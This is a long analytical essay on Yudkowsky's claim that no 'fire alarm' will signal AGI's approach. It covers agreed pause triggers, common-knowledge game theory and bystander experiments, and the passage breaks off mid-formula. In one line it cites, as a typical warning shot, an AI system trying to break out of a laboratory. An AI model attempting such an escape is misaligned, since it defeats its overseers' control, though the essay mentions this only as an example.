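# The no-fire-alarm argument and whether an agreed trigger for pausing AI could create common knowledge

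## The argument and the terms it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. According to the no-fire-alarm argument, no event short of a running AGI will make everyone recognize that AGI is near and that it is time to act, and know that everyone else recognizes it too. People will notice signs, but they will keep arguing about them until very near the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

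Researchers and policy groups have since proposed pause triggers, which are conditions stated in advance that should, once met, start a halt or slowdown of AI development. If Yudkowsky is right about events, a trigger might fire and only start another argument, though it is not obvious that this follows from what he wrote.

### The intelligence explosion

Part of the worry about timing comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

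*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a current account of how such an explosion could happen. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better at research, and this larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

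Several things could limit how much automating AI research speeds up progress. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need hardware and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more. Economists account for ideas getting harder to find with a quantity r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for diminishing returns, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with wide uncertainty, and call the evidence as a whole preliminary and sometimes mixed.

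The phrase "intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning. Chan and colleagues define it as the compression of years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour or training hardware. Ord prefers the term "recursive self-improvement", in which he includes cases where the gains quickly fade. A trigger worded as "the start of an intelligence explosion" would fire at different moments, or never, depending on which definition the judges used.

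Waiting is risky because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare in advance and put those preparations into effect as evidence emerges, which requires people to agree that it has emerged.

### Smoke, fire alarms and warning shots

Yudkowsky took his image from a 1968 experiment in which students filling in a questionnaire in groups tended to stay seated while smoke entered the room. In the debate that followed, *smoke* is evidence of danger that people can see but can reasonably dispute. A *fire alarm* is an event that makes it common knowledge that danger is near enough that people should act and that acting is socially acceptable.

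A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. It has common knowledge, in the technical sense used here, when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Ten people may each notice smoke and still wonder whether the other nine would think them hysterical for leaving.

Under this definition, a fire alarm need not be good evidence of fire. Yudkowsky thinks it is worse evidence than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a real fire. People leave anyway because nobody looks foolish for leaving when an alarm sounds. By the same reasoning, an astonishing AI result could be strong evidence that AGI is near without being an alarm. A much weaker sign could be an alarm if everybody interpreted it the same way and knew that everybody did.

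A *warning shot* is an incident in which an AI system does limited harm, or nearly does harm, and which some take as a sign of worse to come. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, on the reference site AISafety.info, uses *warning shot* for signs of danger and *fire alarm* for signs that general human-level reasoning is near. Its typical warning shot is an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. Its typical fire alarm would be a system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people widely agreed that such reasoning would come soon after. Without that agreement, the medal might still be evidence that such reasoning was near, but it would not be a fire alarm.

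Writers use the term "fire alarm" loosely, though, which matters when someone claims that one has gone off. *Warning shot*, an entry by Yadav and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a fire alarm as creating common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk. This condition is weaker than Yudkowsky's, since a group could agree that AGI is dangerous but disagree by forty years about when it will come. Other writers leave out the social psychology. The AISafety.info page notes that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as having some characteristics of a fire alarm, because public awareness and work on AI safety rose afterwards. That could be true without ChatGPT being a fire alarm in the sense of the 2017 essay, which requires more than attention.

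The term "warning shot" has a similar problem. *What is a "warning shot"?*, another AISafety.info page, says that in its broadest sense the term covers any event caused by AI that inspires concern. The essayist Gwern objects, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happened, so one person sees a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that the company has already patched. On this view most warning shots are ambiguous evidence, like smoke. An incident becomes an alarm only if it also leaves people in no doubt about how everyone else interprets it.

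### The plan to wait

Yudkowsky was responding to people who held that AGI was so far off that nobody could yet do productive work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He thought this view contained an unspoken plan to wait for some later event that would show AGI was near, when everyone would know it was all right to start. He argues against that plan in the essay. The action he considers is alignment research, not a halt to AI development, and he does not discuss pause triggers.

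His first complaint is that people who want to leave alignment for later have no schedule for the work, and he concludes that they are procrastinating. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Anyone who proposed to do nothing yet should be able to say what work to start and how many years before the landing to start it.

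Most of the essay's middle then explains why even leading scientists realize so late that a breakthrough is coming, and why each impressive AI result leaves room for doubt about what it means. From this he predicts flatly that there will be no alarm.

His second argument against waiting, which readers tend to confuse with the first, is what he calls the law of continued failure. An institution that fails badly and obviously at a problem today will probably fail again after the next shock, because one competent enough to respond well to the shock would usually have been competent enough to avoid the original mistake. So even if a clear sign did arrive, he would not expect the people who had dismissed the problem to start handling it well. This argument doesn't depend on embarrassment or common knowledge, so it would hold even if everything he says about alarms were wrong.

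He adds that in MIRI's early fundraising, people who had donated the previous year were likely to donate again, while people who had planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He suggests that people who intend to work on alignment later test their sincerity by spending a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they can devise now, and publishing it even though it isn't good enough.

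Eight years later, Yudkowsky still opposed waiting. He and Nate Soares advise against holding out for a warning that "jolts everybody to their senses" in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow that clearer warnings may come, and that these would help far more if people had prepared for them. This leaves some room for arrangements made in advance.

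### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky did not number his premises. The part of the essay that concerns alarms comes down to three:

1. People in groups hold back from responding to a danger that they can dispute, because they fear how others will judge them.
2. Common knowledge that action is due removes that fear.
3. Every sign of AGI, short of AGI itself, will stay open to dispute.

*Therefore no event will supply the common knowledge in time.*

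The conclusion depends almost entirely on premise 3 and the assumption that a sign people can reasonably dispute cannot produce an agreement that they all know they share. Premises 1 and 2 explain why the conclusion matters, since the lack of an alarm would do no harm if people acted on danger as readily in a group as they do alone.

There is also a gap between this conclusion and the essay's advice to act despite the discomfort because the alternative is acting too late. Under premise 2, common knowledge is enough to free people from their fear, but other things might free them too. The step from "no alarm will come" to "those who wait for one will wait until it is too late" therefore requires assuming that little else will get them moving. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts and the essay's most thorough critic, challenges this step. She tentatively grants that fear of looking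 frightened makes people slower to act, but she denies that it stops them and doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or need one.

### What if everyone believed it?

Yudkowsky has a test for people who object that embarrassment has nothing to do with why they hold back. They say that the timing of AGI is uncertain, and that a 50% chance within some number of years is too little to act on.

Suppose you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within N years, and a policy P feels premature to you. Now suppose everyone else on Earth gives AGI the same 50% chance and thinks P is the right thing to do at those odds. Only other people's beliefs differ between the two cases, so if P no longer feels premature, he says, your hesitation was not really about whether AGI would take much longer than N years.

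Suppose a laboratory head gives even odds that AGI will arrive within ten years, but thinks it would be rash to move a tenth of her researchers to safety work. If she would consider the move prudent in a world where every rival laboratory gave the same odds and approved of it, then her reluctance isn't due to the lack of a better forecast.

Yudkowsky's test works well for choices where the work is worth roughly the same whatever others do, but less well for a pause. A company that stops training alone may lose its lead and change nothing else, whereas one that stops along with its rivals may get what it wanted. Its director could therefore fail the test even if embarrassment never held her back. She would feel quite differently once everyone agreed because the agreement would change what a pause could achieve. The thought experiment shows that hesitation can depend on other people's beliefs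 while the odds stay fixed, but it does not show whether the cause is fear of ridicule or a sensible reluctance to move alone.

### From events to triggers

The broadest of the proposed triggers is the *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated measure if an AI system turns out to have a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model must make sure that users cannot get this help from it and that terrorists cannot steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development when the capability comes close. Under this scheme, a developer has to pause only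 if its protections are not ready.

Other proposals put the halt or slowdown at the centre:

- *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a single set of "pause thresholds" for an AGI project under government control, where no competitor could gain by ignoring them.
- The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes a threshold made up of technical benchmarks, which a panel of experts would confirm. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention.
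- The Institute for Progress, a think tank known as IFP, suggested in August 2026 setting thresholds for the automation of AI research itself, with incentives to shift resources once a company exceeds them.

These schemes all try to have the argument early. Karnofsky writes that adopting an if-then commitment "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent", so people who expect the capability next year can sign the same document as people who think it will never arrive. *Let's build a fire alarm for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the same lesson from Yudkowsky's essay. It accepts that no alarm exists and proposes that people make one.

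To turn the essay into an argument against triggers, one needs a further premise:

4. People act on a trigger only if its firing creates common knowledge that action is due.

Yudkowsky does not state this in his essay. He comes closest when he remarks that nobody had described such an alarm and argued convincingly how much time it would leave, and that if one person did, the next would propose something completely different. That remark casts doubt on whether people would agree on an alarm, but it has little bearing on what would happen if they had agreed.

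Premise 4 also depends on premise 3. Suppose MacAskill's panel announces that AI systems have crossed the threshold, but one company replies that the benchmarks reward test-taking, and the others watch to see who stops first. The trigger has then become an ambiguous sign, like smoke without a fire alarm. But Yudkowsky made his prediction about signs whose meaning nobody had fixed beforehand, whereas the parties agreed in advance on what the panel's ruling would mean. The argument applies to agreed triggers only if the ruling remains as open to dispute as the evidence behind it.

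Each premise leaves questions open. For premise 1, the question is whether people in groups fail to act because they fear looking foolish or because they take others' calm as evidence that all is well. For premise 2, it is how much common knowledge people need to act together, if they need any. Premise 3 is a forecast from 2017, so the questions are whether any event since then has ended the dispute and whether something about AI keeps such disputes open. For premise 4, the questions are whether an agreement made in advance can give a sign the shared meaning it would otherwise lack, and whether the parties would keep to the agreement once stopping became expensive. Premise 4 may also be too strong, if a law or a single authority could enforce a pause on companies that still disputed the need for one.

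## What common knowledge is and how it changes decisions

Yudkowsky's argument relies on common knowledge, which philosophers and economists have studied since the 1960s, largely through small mathematical games. Their work supports part of what he wrote, but it also suggests that people can often act together with somewhat less than common knowledge, and that common knowledge may not be enough for them to do so when their interests conflict.

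### The formal definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines mutual and common knowledge using K(A), which means "everyone in the group knows A". A is mutual knowledge if K(A) is true, and common knowledge if K(A), K(K(A)), K(K(K(A))) and so on without end are all true.

Nobody can think an infinite list of thoughts, so the philosopher David Lewis, in his 1969 book *Convention*, treated the list as a chain of implications that nobody has to work through. He started from something public, such as a spoken announcement. Suppose everyone in the group knows about the announcement, anyone who knows about it also knows that everyone else does, and everyone can infer A from it. If the members also know that they all reason alike, every line of the list follows.

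In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge in terms of what people can rule out. If Alice and Bob both know A, but Alice cannot rule out that Bob doubts A, then A is not common knowledge between them. It is common knowledge only if no chain of the form "for all Alice knows, Bob may think that for all he knows, Alice may think...", however long, ends in a situation where A is false.

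In the formal theory, people can know only what is true, so a false alarm cannot give anyone common knowledge of a fire. Lewis was analysing shared reasons to believe, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because nothing guarantees that the belief is true. When an alarm rings by mistake, the people in the building still have common knowledge that it is ringing and that people leave when it rings, which is enough to empty the building.

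An announcement can change what people do even when it tells them nothing new about the facts, because it can tell them what other people know. In an old puzzle, two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each knows that at least one person is messy, but not that the other knows it. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, so each now knows that the other knows. He says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, concluded that she herself was messy, and wiped her face at once. At the second ring both reach for a napkin.

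### Common knowledge among whom?

All these definitions refer to a particular group. If the heads of three AI companies hear an alarming test result in the same closed meeting, the result is common knowledge among them, but not among their governments, which may not have heard of it, or among the public.

Who needs to share the common knowledge depends on the action. A voluntary pause requires the companies that could break it to expect one another to stop. The same is true of governments in a treaty, and a law may require legislators to believe that voters see the danger too. Yudkowsky wrote about what everybody would know, but some of these actions require common knowledge only within a smaller group. A handful of developers could have common knowledge that a pause is due while the rest of the world is still arguing about it.

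Who talks to whom also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the game theorist Michael Chwe in which four people are each willing to join a revolt if at least three of the four take part. If they stand in a square and each talks only to her two neighbours, everyone knows of three willing people, counting herself, but nobody revolts. Each knows that her two neighbours have not heard from each other, so she cannot count on them to take the risk. If the same number of links is rearranged so that three people all talk to one another and the fourth talks to just one of them, the three revolt, because their willingness is common knowledge among them.

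Public events can also create common knowledge in a group too large for everyone to talk to each other. Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) applies the idea to ceremonies, where people watch the same thing and see one another watching. But a public event can fail to create common knowledge if some people miss it, suspect that others missed it, or doubt that others will draw the same conclusion.

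For AI, the serious risk is that others will draw a different conclusion. A striking benchmark score may soon be common knowledge among researchers even if they don't agree on what it means for AGI, let alone expect one another to agree.

A theorem by Aumann shows how demanding such agreement is. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and update them correctly on what each learns. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. AI researchers disagree openly about when AGI will come, so at least one of these conditions must fail. They may have started from different assumptions, or they may not trust one another's reasoning. Publicity alone won't remove such a disagreement, but an alarm doesn't have to remove it. Two people can give quite different odds that the building is on fire and still both leave when the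 bell rings.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) presents a case where a few levels of "I know that you know" are not nearly as good as infinitely many.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat where their favourite chef is cooking. He is at branch A of a restaurant with probability 51% and at branch B with probability 49%. If both women go to the branch where he is, each gains 2. A woman who goes to B alone loses 4 because of an exorbitant parking fee. Otherwise, a woman gains nothing.

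Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has the same small chance of going missing.

If Joanna has received no message, the chef is almost certainly at A, since the only other possibility is that he is at B and the first message got lost. So she goes to A.

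If Lizzi knows the chef is at B but has received no confirmation, either her message went missing, or it arrived and Joanna's reply went missing. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can go missing only if the message got through. So Lizzi thinks it more likely than not that Joanna has heard nothing and is heading for A. If Lizzi went to B, she would be more likely to lose 4 than to gain 2, so her average payoff would be below −1. She therefore goes to A as well, even though she knows the chef isn't there.

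Joanna is in the same position when she has received Lizzi's message but no answer to her own confirmation. She has to worry that Lizzi never got the confirmation and is therefore going to A. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so even after seventeen messages they both go to A, as if they had never communicated.

In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) found that the failure persists in a more realistic set-up, where more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. AI developers who met in twos and threes to reassure one another might run into the same problem.

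Rubinstein thought the result clashed with what we would expect people to do, which is to go to B after seventeen messages. One explanation is that real people don't reason this way and don't expect others to. The philosopher Harvey Lederman points out that the argument assumes common knowledge that both players are perfectly rational. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will simply go to B after a few messages, going to B becomes rational, and the two can meet there.

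Lederman goes further and doubts that people ever have common knowledge of anything. Suppose Alice and Bob are looking at a toy boat whose mast is 300 cm tall. For all Alice knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it might look 298 cm tall to her. Repeating this step eventually brings the height down to 100 cm, so Alice and Bob lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replies that the chain breaks wherever people can rule out some of the heights in between, which he thinks they often can. But if Lederman is right, people coordinate every day without common knowledge, so Yudkowsky's second premise cannot mean that coordination requires it.

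### Nearly common knowledge

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) offered a weaker notion that game theorists now use in place of common knowledge. A fact is *common p-belief* in a group if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. This definition keeps the infinitely many levels of common knowledge but lowers the certainty required at each. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, the players know things for certain but only up to some level.

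Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain why the weaker notion can be enough. Two generals can defeat an unprepared enemy only if both attack. Each gains 1 from a joint attack, loses M if he attacks alone and gets 0 if he stays in camp. Attacking is worthwhile if a general thinks the other will attack with probability at least M/(M+1). If M is 4, he has to be at least 80% sure. So if it is common 0.8-belief that the enemy is unprepared, both can attack, and neither has a reason to stay in camp.

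The result extends to any game with finitely many players and actions, and to any plan that each player would strictly prefer to follow if the others followed it and the situation were common knowledge. For each such plan, there is some p below 1 at which common p-belief is enough to keep the players following it.

The mail game fails this test because of the confirmations. At every step, a player who is still waiting for a reply is only about 50% sure that her last message arrived. Suppose instead that Lizzi's computer sends a single message, with a 1% chance of going missing, and nobody confirms anything. Lizzi is 99% sure that Joanna has it. If it arrives, Joanna is certain that it did, and they have common 0.99-belief that the chef is at B, so both can go there. Fewer messages work better because Lizzi isn't expecting a reply, so not getting one doesn't make her doubt that her message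 arrived.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* reaches a similar result by adding a mediator who informs both players on equal terms. If the messages are reliable enough, the players can coordinate on the riskier but more rewarding choice with only mutual knowledge. This suggests that one announcement from a source all AI developers watch may help them coordinate better than a long exchange of assurances.

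Choosing from a continuous scale adds a complication. Morris and Shin imagine their generals back home, meeting every weekend somewhere along a Main Street with an open-air bar at one end and an indoor restaurant at the other. The generals prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, and each loses more the further apart they end up. One general can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right.

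The two people can't vary their meeting place with the weather unless the forecast is perfect. Each moves a little towards where the other would be if the forecast were wrong. The other then adjusts to that, and the adjustments stop only when both go to the same spot whatever the weather.

If AI developers resemble these generals, an agreement to slow down in proportion to the danger would need much more certainty than an agreement to stop. A few fixed levels of slowdown might avoid this problem, because the result that requires less certainty applies when there are finitely many options.

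### Two developers and an alarm

An alarm can change people's decisions even if it is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two AI developers must each decide whether to pause or continue, without seeing the other's decision. A developer that continues gets 0. If both pause, each gets +10 if AI is dangerous and −2 if it is not. A developer that pauses alone gets −4, because it loses ground to its rival and any danger remains.

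Let d be the probability that AI is dangerous and q the probability that the other developer pauses. A joint pause is then worth 10d − 2(1 − d) on average, which simplifies to 12d − 2. So

value of pausing = q(12d − 2) − 4(1 − q).

Suppose a developer's tests convince it that there is a 90% chance of danger. Nobody else has seen the tests, and the developer thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival will pause. A joint pause would be worth 8.8, but it is unlikely to happen.

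Suppose instead that a public alarm sounds. It is poor evidence, so both developers think there is only a 30% chance of danger, and a joint pause is worth just 1.6. But each developer is 95% sure that the other will pause in response.

| | Chance of danger | Chance that the other pauses | Value of pausing | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | 90% | 20% | −1.44 | 0 |
| Public alarm | 30% | 95% | +1.32 | 0 |

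The developer rightly continues when danger is very likely and rightly pauses when it is fairly unlikely. This illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that an alarm can be weaker evidence than smoke and still get people out of the building. He explained this by fear of embarrassment, but the example only requires that the developer be worse off if it pauses alone, whether because it loses business or because it looks foolish.

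The strength of the evidence still matters because it determines how confident each developer must be that the other will pause. If the chance of danger is 90%, pausing is worthwhile when the other developer's chance of pausing exceeds about 31%. At a 30% chance of danger, that threshold rises to about 71%. If the chance of danger is below one in six, pausing isn't worthwhile even if the other developer is certain to join.

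I have simply assumed the 95%, though, and it carries most of the argument.

 

Even if both developers had common knowledge of the danger, each would do best to continue if it expected the other to continue. Both pausing and both continuing are stable outcomes, and common knowledge of the danger doesn't determine which one happens. The developers also need a shared expectation about what people do when the alarm sounds. Office workers have that expectation because they have been through fire drills. This is why the definition of a fire alarm includes the idea that action is due, and an agreed trigger would have to supply that part.

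### When one developer gains from the other's pause

So far neither developer has wanted the other to pause alone. Now suppose a developer gets 3 if it continues while its rival pauses, perhaps because it wins the rival's customers. Continuing is then worth 3q, and pausing is better only if q(12d − 1) is greater than 4.

At 30% danger, both developers would continue even if everyone heard the alarm. A developer certain that the other will pause still gets a payoff of 3 from continuing, compared with 1.6 from pausing too. At 90% danger, a joint pause has a payoff of 8.8, and pausing is the better choice once the other developer's chance of pausing exceeds about 41%.

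When the danger is between roughly 17% and 42%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both paused than if both continued, but each does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. Neither is confused about what the other knows or intends, so common knowledge doesn't help them, and they need something that changes the payoffs instead.

A penalty could do this. Suppose a developer that continues while the other pauses loses 4 instead of gaining 3. At 30% danger, pausing is worthwhile once the other's chance of pausing exceeds about 42%, compared with 71% when continuing has a payoff of 0. Morris and Shin found the same effect with their generals. When a general who stays in camp suffers as much from a failed attack as the one who attacked, coordination becomes possible under any system of communication, as long as the enemy is likely enough to be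 unprepared.

Publicity therefore solves coordination problems, in which each party wants to pause if the other does, but not every conflict of interest. Whether it would be enough to get AI developers to pause depends on how much each expects to gain by continuing alone and how dangerous each thinks AI is.

### How much weight a public signal gets

People's desire to act as others do makes an alarm useful, but it can also make them rely on the alarm too much. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a game in which people want their actions to fit both the facts and what others do. *Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2021) describes each person in this game as aiming partly at an underlying value and partly at the value they expect the others to settle on.

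Suppose everyone sees the same public signal and also has their own private signal. Both signals help people judge the facts, but only the public one helps them predict what others will do, because everyone has seen it. So people give it extra weight.

The weight a person gives the public signal is a/(a + b(1 − r)), where r is the share of their concern that goes to matching others, and a and b are the precision of the public and private signals (one divided by the variance of the error). When the two signals are equally precise, the public signal gets half the weight if people care only about the facts, two-thirds if they care equally about the facts and about matching others, and five-sixths if matching others makes up 80% of their concern.

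A modest warning can change people's decisions a great deal, which can be an advantage for an alarm. But reassurance can have just as much effect. If a respected institute announced that the danger was low, developers whose own tests looked bad would be inclined to follow the announcement, partly because they would expect their rivals to follow it.

Morris and Shin conclude that more public information always helps when people have no useful private information, but may not when they have independent sources. The economist Lars Svensson replied in a 2006 comment that their paper is "Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con". The algebra partly supports him. If the aim is for people's actions to fit the facts, making the public signal slightly more precise can do harm only when it is less than one-eighth as precise as the private signals. Most public statistics are easily more precise than that,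 but public statements about AI might not be if developers know far more about their unreleased systems than outsiders do.

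## Experiments on why groups fail to react to danger

The first two premises of the no-fire-alarm argument are that fear of others' judgment keeps people in groups from reacting to danger, and that common knowledge removes this fear. Psychologists have tested the first premise since the 1960s. They have good evidence that people react less when they are in groups, but fear of judgment is only one of several reasons. They have tested the second premise much less.

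### The smoke-filled room

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, by Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), reports the experiment behind Yudkowsky's image. Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, smoke began to come through a wall vent. If nobody reported it within six minutes, the experimenters ended the session.

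| Who was in the room | Number tested | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 students | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 students | 10% |
| Three real participants | 8 groups | 38% |

The last row is the most surprising. If the three students had acted independently, each as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, 98% of the groups would have reported it. The actual figure is what you would expect if each student had independently had about a 14% chance of reporting it. So ordinary students kept one another nearly as passive as the actors did.

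The samples were small. With one report from ten students, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. But chance can't explain the drop from 98% to 38%.

Students in groups reacted later partly because they took longer to notice the smoke. Within five seconds, 63% of the students who were alone had noticed it, compared with 26% of those who had company, perhaps because people avoid looking around in front of strangers.

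In interviews afterwards, the students who had stayed silent about the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Most took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

Only one of the 24 students in the three-person groups reported the smoke within the first four minutes, but the experiment stopped at six minutes, so nobody knows how many would have reported it by the tenth. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because the result fits two views equally well: Katja Grace's view that embarrassment slows people down, and the view that they will sit there until it is too late.

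### Why they stayed seated

There are at least four explanations:

- **Fear of looking foolish.** The students suspect a fire but don't want to seem panicky.
- **Reading others' calm as evidence.** Each student sees that the others look relaxed and concludes that the smoke is probably harmless.
- **Diffusion of responsibility.** Each student thinks that somebody ought to report the smoke, but feels less obliged to do it because others could.
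- **Reluctance to make a bid.** Grace suggests that someone who leaves is also proposing that everybody leave, which is a bigger step than looking after oneself.

Yudkowsky combines the first two explanations. He describes people trying to look calm while they watch others do the same, and calls the result *pluralistic ignorance*, where most people privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others don't. Latané and Darley put more weight on the second. The difference matters because a student who is hiding his fear needs permission to leave, but one who has been reassured needs better information.

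The interviews favour the second explanation, since the silent students said they had stopped believing there was a fire. But Yudkowsky thinks people mistake their own fear of embarrassment for doubt about the danger. If he is right, students who stayed silent out of embarrassment would have said the same thing. Latané and Darley's 1970 book *The Unresponsive Bystander* reports that participants kept denying that the other people present had affected them at all, which is another reason to distrust what they said about their motives.

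Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) describes another of their experiments, which isolates the third explanation. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, and one of them appeared to have a seizure. Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. The listeners couldn't see one another, so they couldn't have taken reassurance from calm faces, and they had no audience to laugh at them. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, personality and background were weak predictors of who would help.

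Latané and Darley later tried to measure the explanations separately, in *Help in a Crisis* (1976). They put people in separate cubicles with cameras and screens, and varied whether a participant could see another bystander and whether that bystander could see the participant. People helped less often when they merely knew that another bystander existed, even less often if they could see the other person doing nothing or if the other person could see them, and least often if both were true. Fear of judgment therefore has its own effect, as premise 1 requires, but so do the other two causes, and people hold back even when nobody can see them.

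*Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?* (Darley, Teger and Lewis, 1973) gives the best evidence that seeing other people's faces can also help people respond. Participants were drawing when they heard a crash and cries of pain from the next room. Of those working alone, 90% responded, compared with 80% of pairs sitting face to face and only 20% of pairs sitting back to back. The people who faced each other saw each other startle before either had time to look composed, so each knew that the other had also taken the noise for an accident.

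The face-to-face pairs came close to having common knowledge without any alarm. Their result supports premise 2, but it doesn't show that they overcame embarrassment. They may have had better evidence, because a partner's startled face suggested that the partner also thought something was wrong.

None of these experiments tests Grace's suggestion directly. A direct test would compare people who can leave without affecting anyone with people whose departure would interrupt the whole group. Her explanation seems more relevant to a pause than to smoke, since a company that stops training and calls on its rivals to follow is openly making a bid.

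### When the danger is plain

Later research suggests the bystander effect is smaller than it appeared in the smoke experiment. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes covering more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. By a common conversion, an effect of that size would lower a reporting rate of 75% to about 61%, whereas two calm actors in the smoke-filled room lowered it to 10%.

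The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. Fischer and colleagues explain that people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more agitated and so more likely to help. In *The unresponsive bystander*, an earlier experiment by Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, 50% of participants who were alone went to help when the man was small and skinny, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

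Fischer and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis found that danger weakened the bystander effect, and that the effect disappeared or reversed in certain dangerous emergencies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, an analysis of how onlookers tried to intervene in a police killing, cites the meta-analysis for a stronger claim, that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse.

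This result is hard to apply to AI because the large man was both more dangerous and more obviously dangerous. People who fear AGI think the danger is enormous, but they can't point to anything as obvious as a large man attacking a woman. The meta-analysis counts against premise 1 if people act because the stakes are high, but it supports Yudkowsky if they act because the danger is unmistakable, since he was talking about dangers that people can dispute. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, which favours the second reading.

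The results also depend on whether one counts individuals or groups. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present.

This can happen even if most individuals do nothing. If fifteen people watch a fight and each has an independent 15% chance of stepping in, there is a 91% chance that at least one will. (In the smoke-filled room, by contrast, adding people made it less likely that anyone would act.) One person is enough to call the fire brigade, and perhaps one researcher is enough to warn the public about an AI system. But a single developer that carries on may defeat a pause, so a high chance that somebody will react is little reassurance there.

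### When everyone knows that help is needed

If one helper is enough, common knowledge can make each person less likely to act. Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group gains b if at least one person helps, but anyone who helps loses c, which is less than b, so each person would rather someone else did it.

Let s be the chance that each person stays put. Someone who volunteers is sure of b − c. Someone who stays put gets b unless all n − 1 others stay put too, which is worth b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹) on average. If everyone is to be equally willing to do either, these must be equal, so

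sⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

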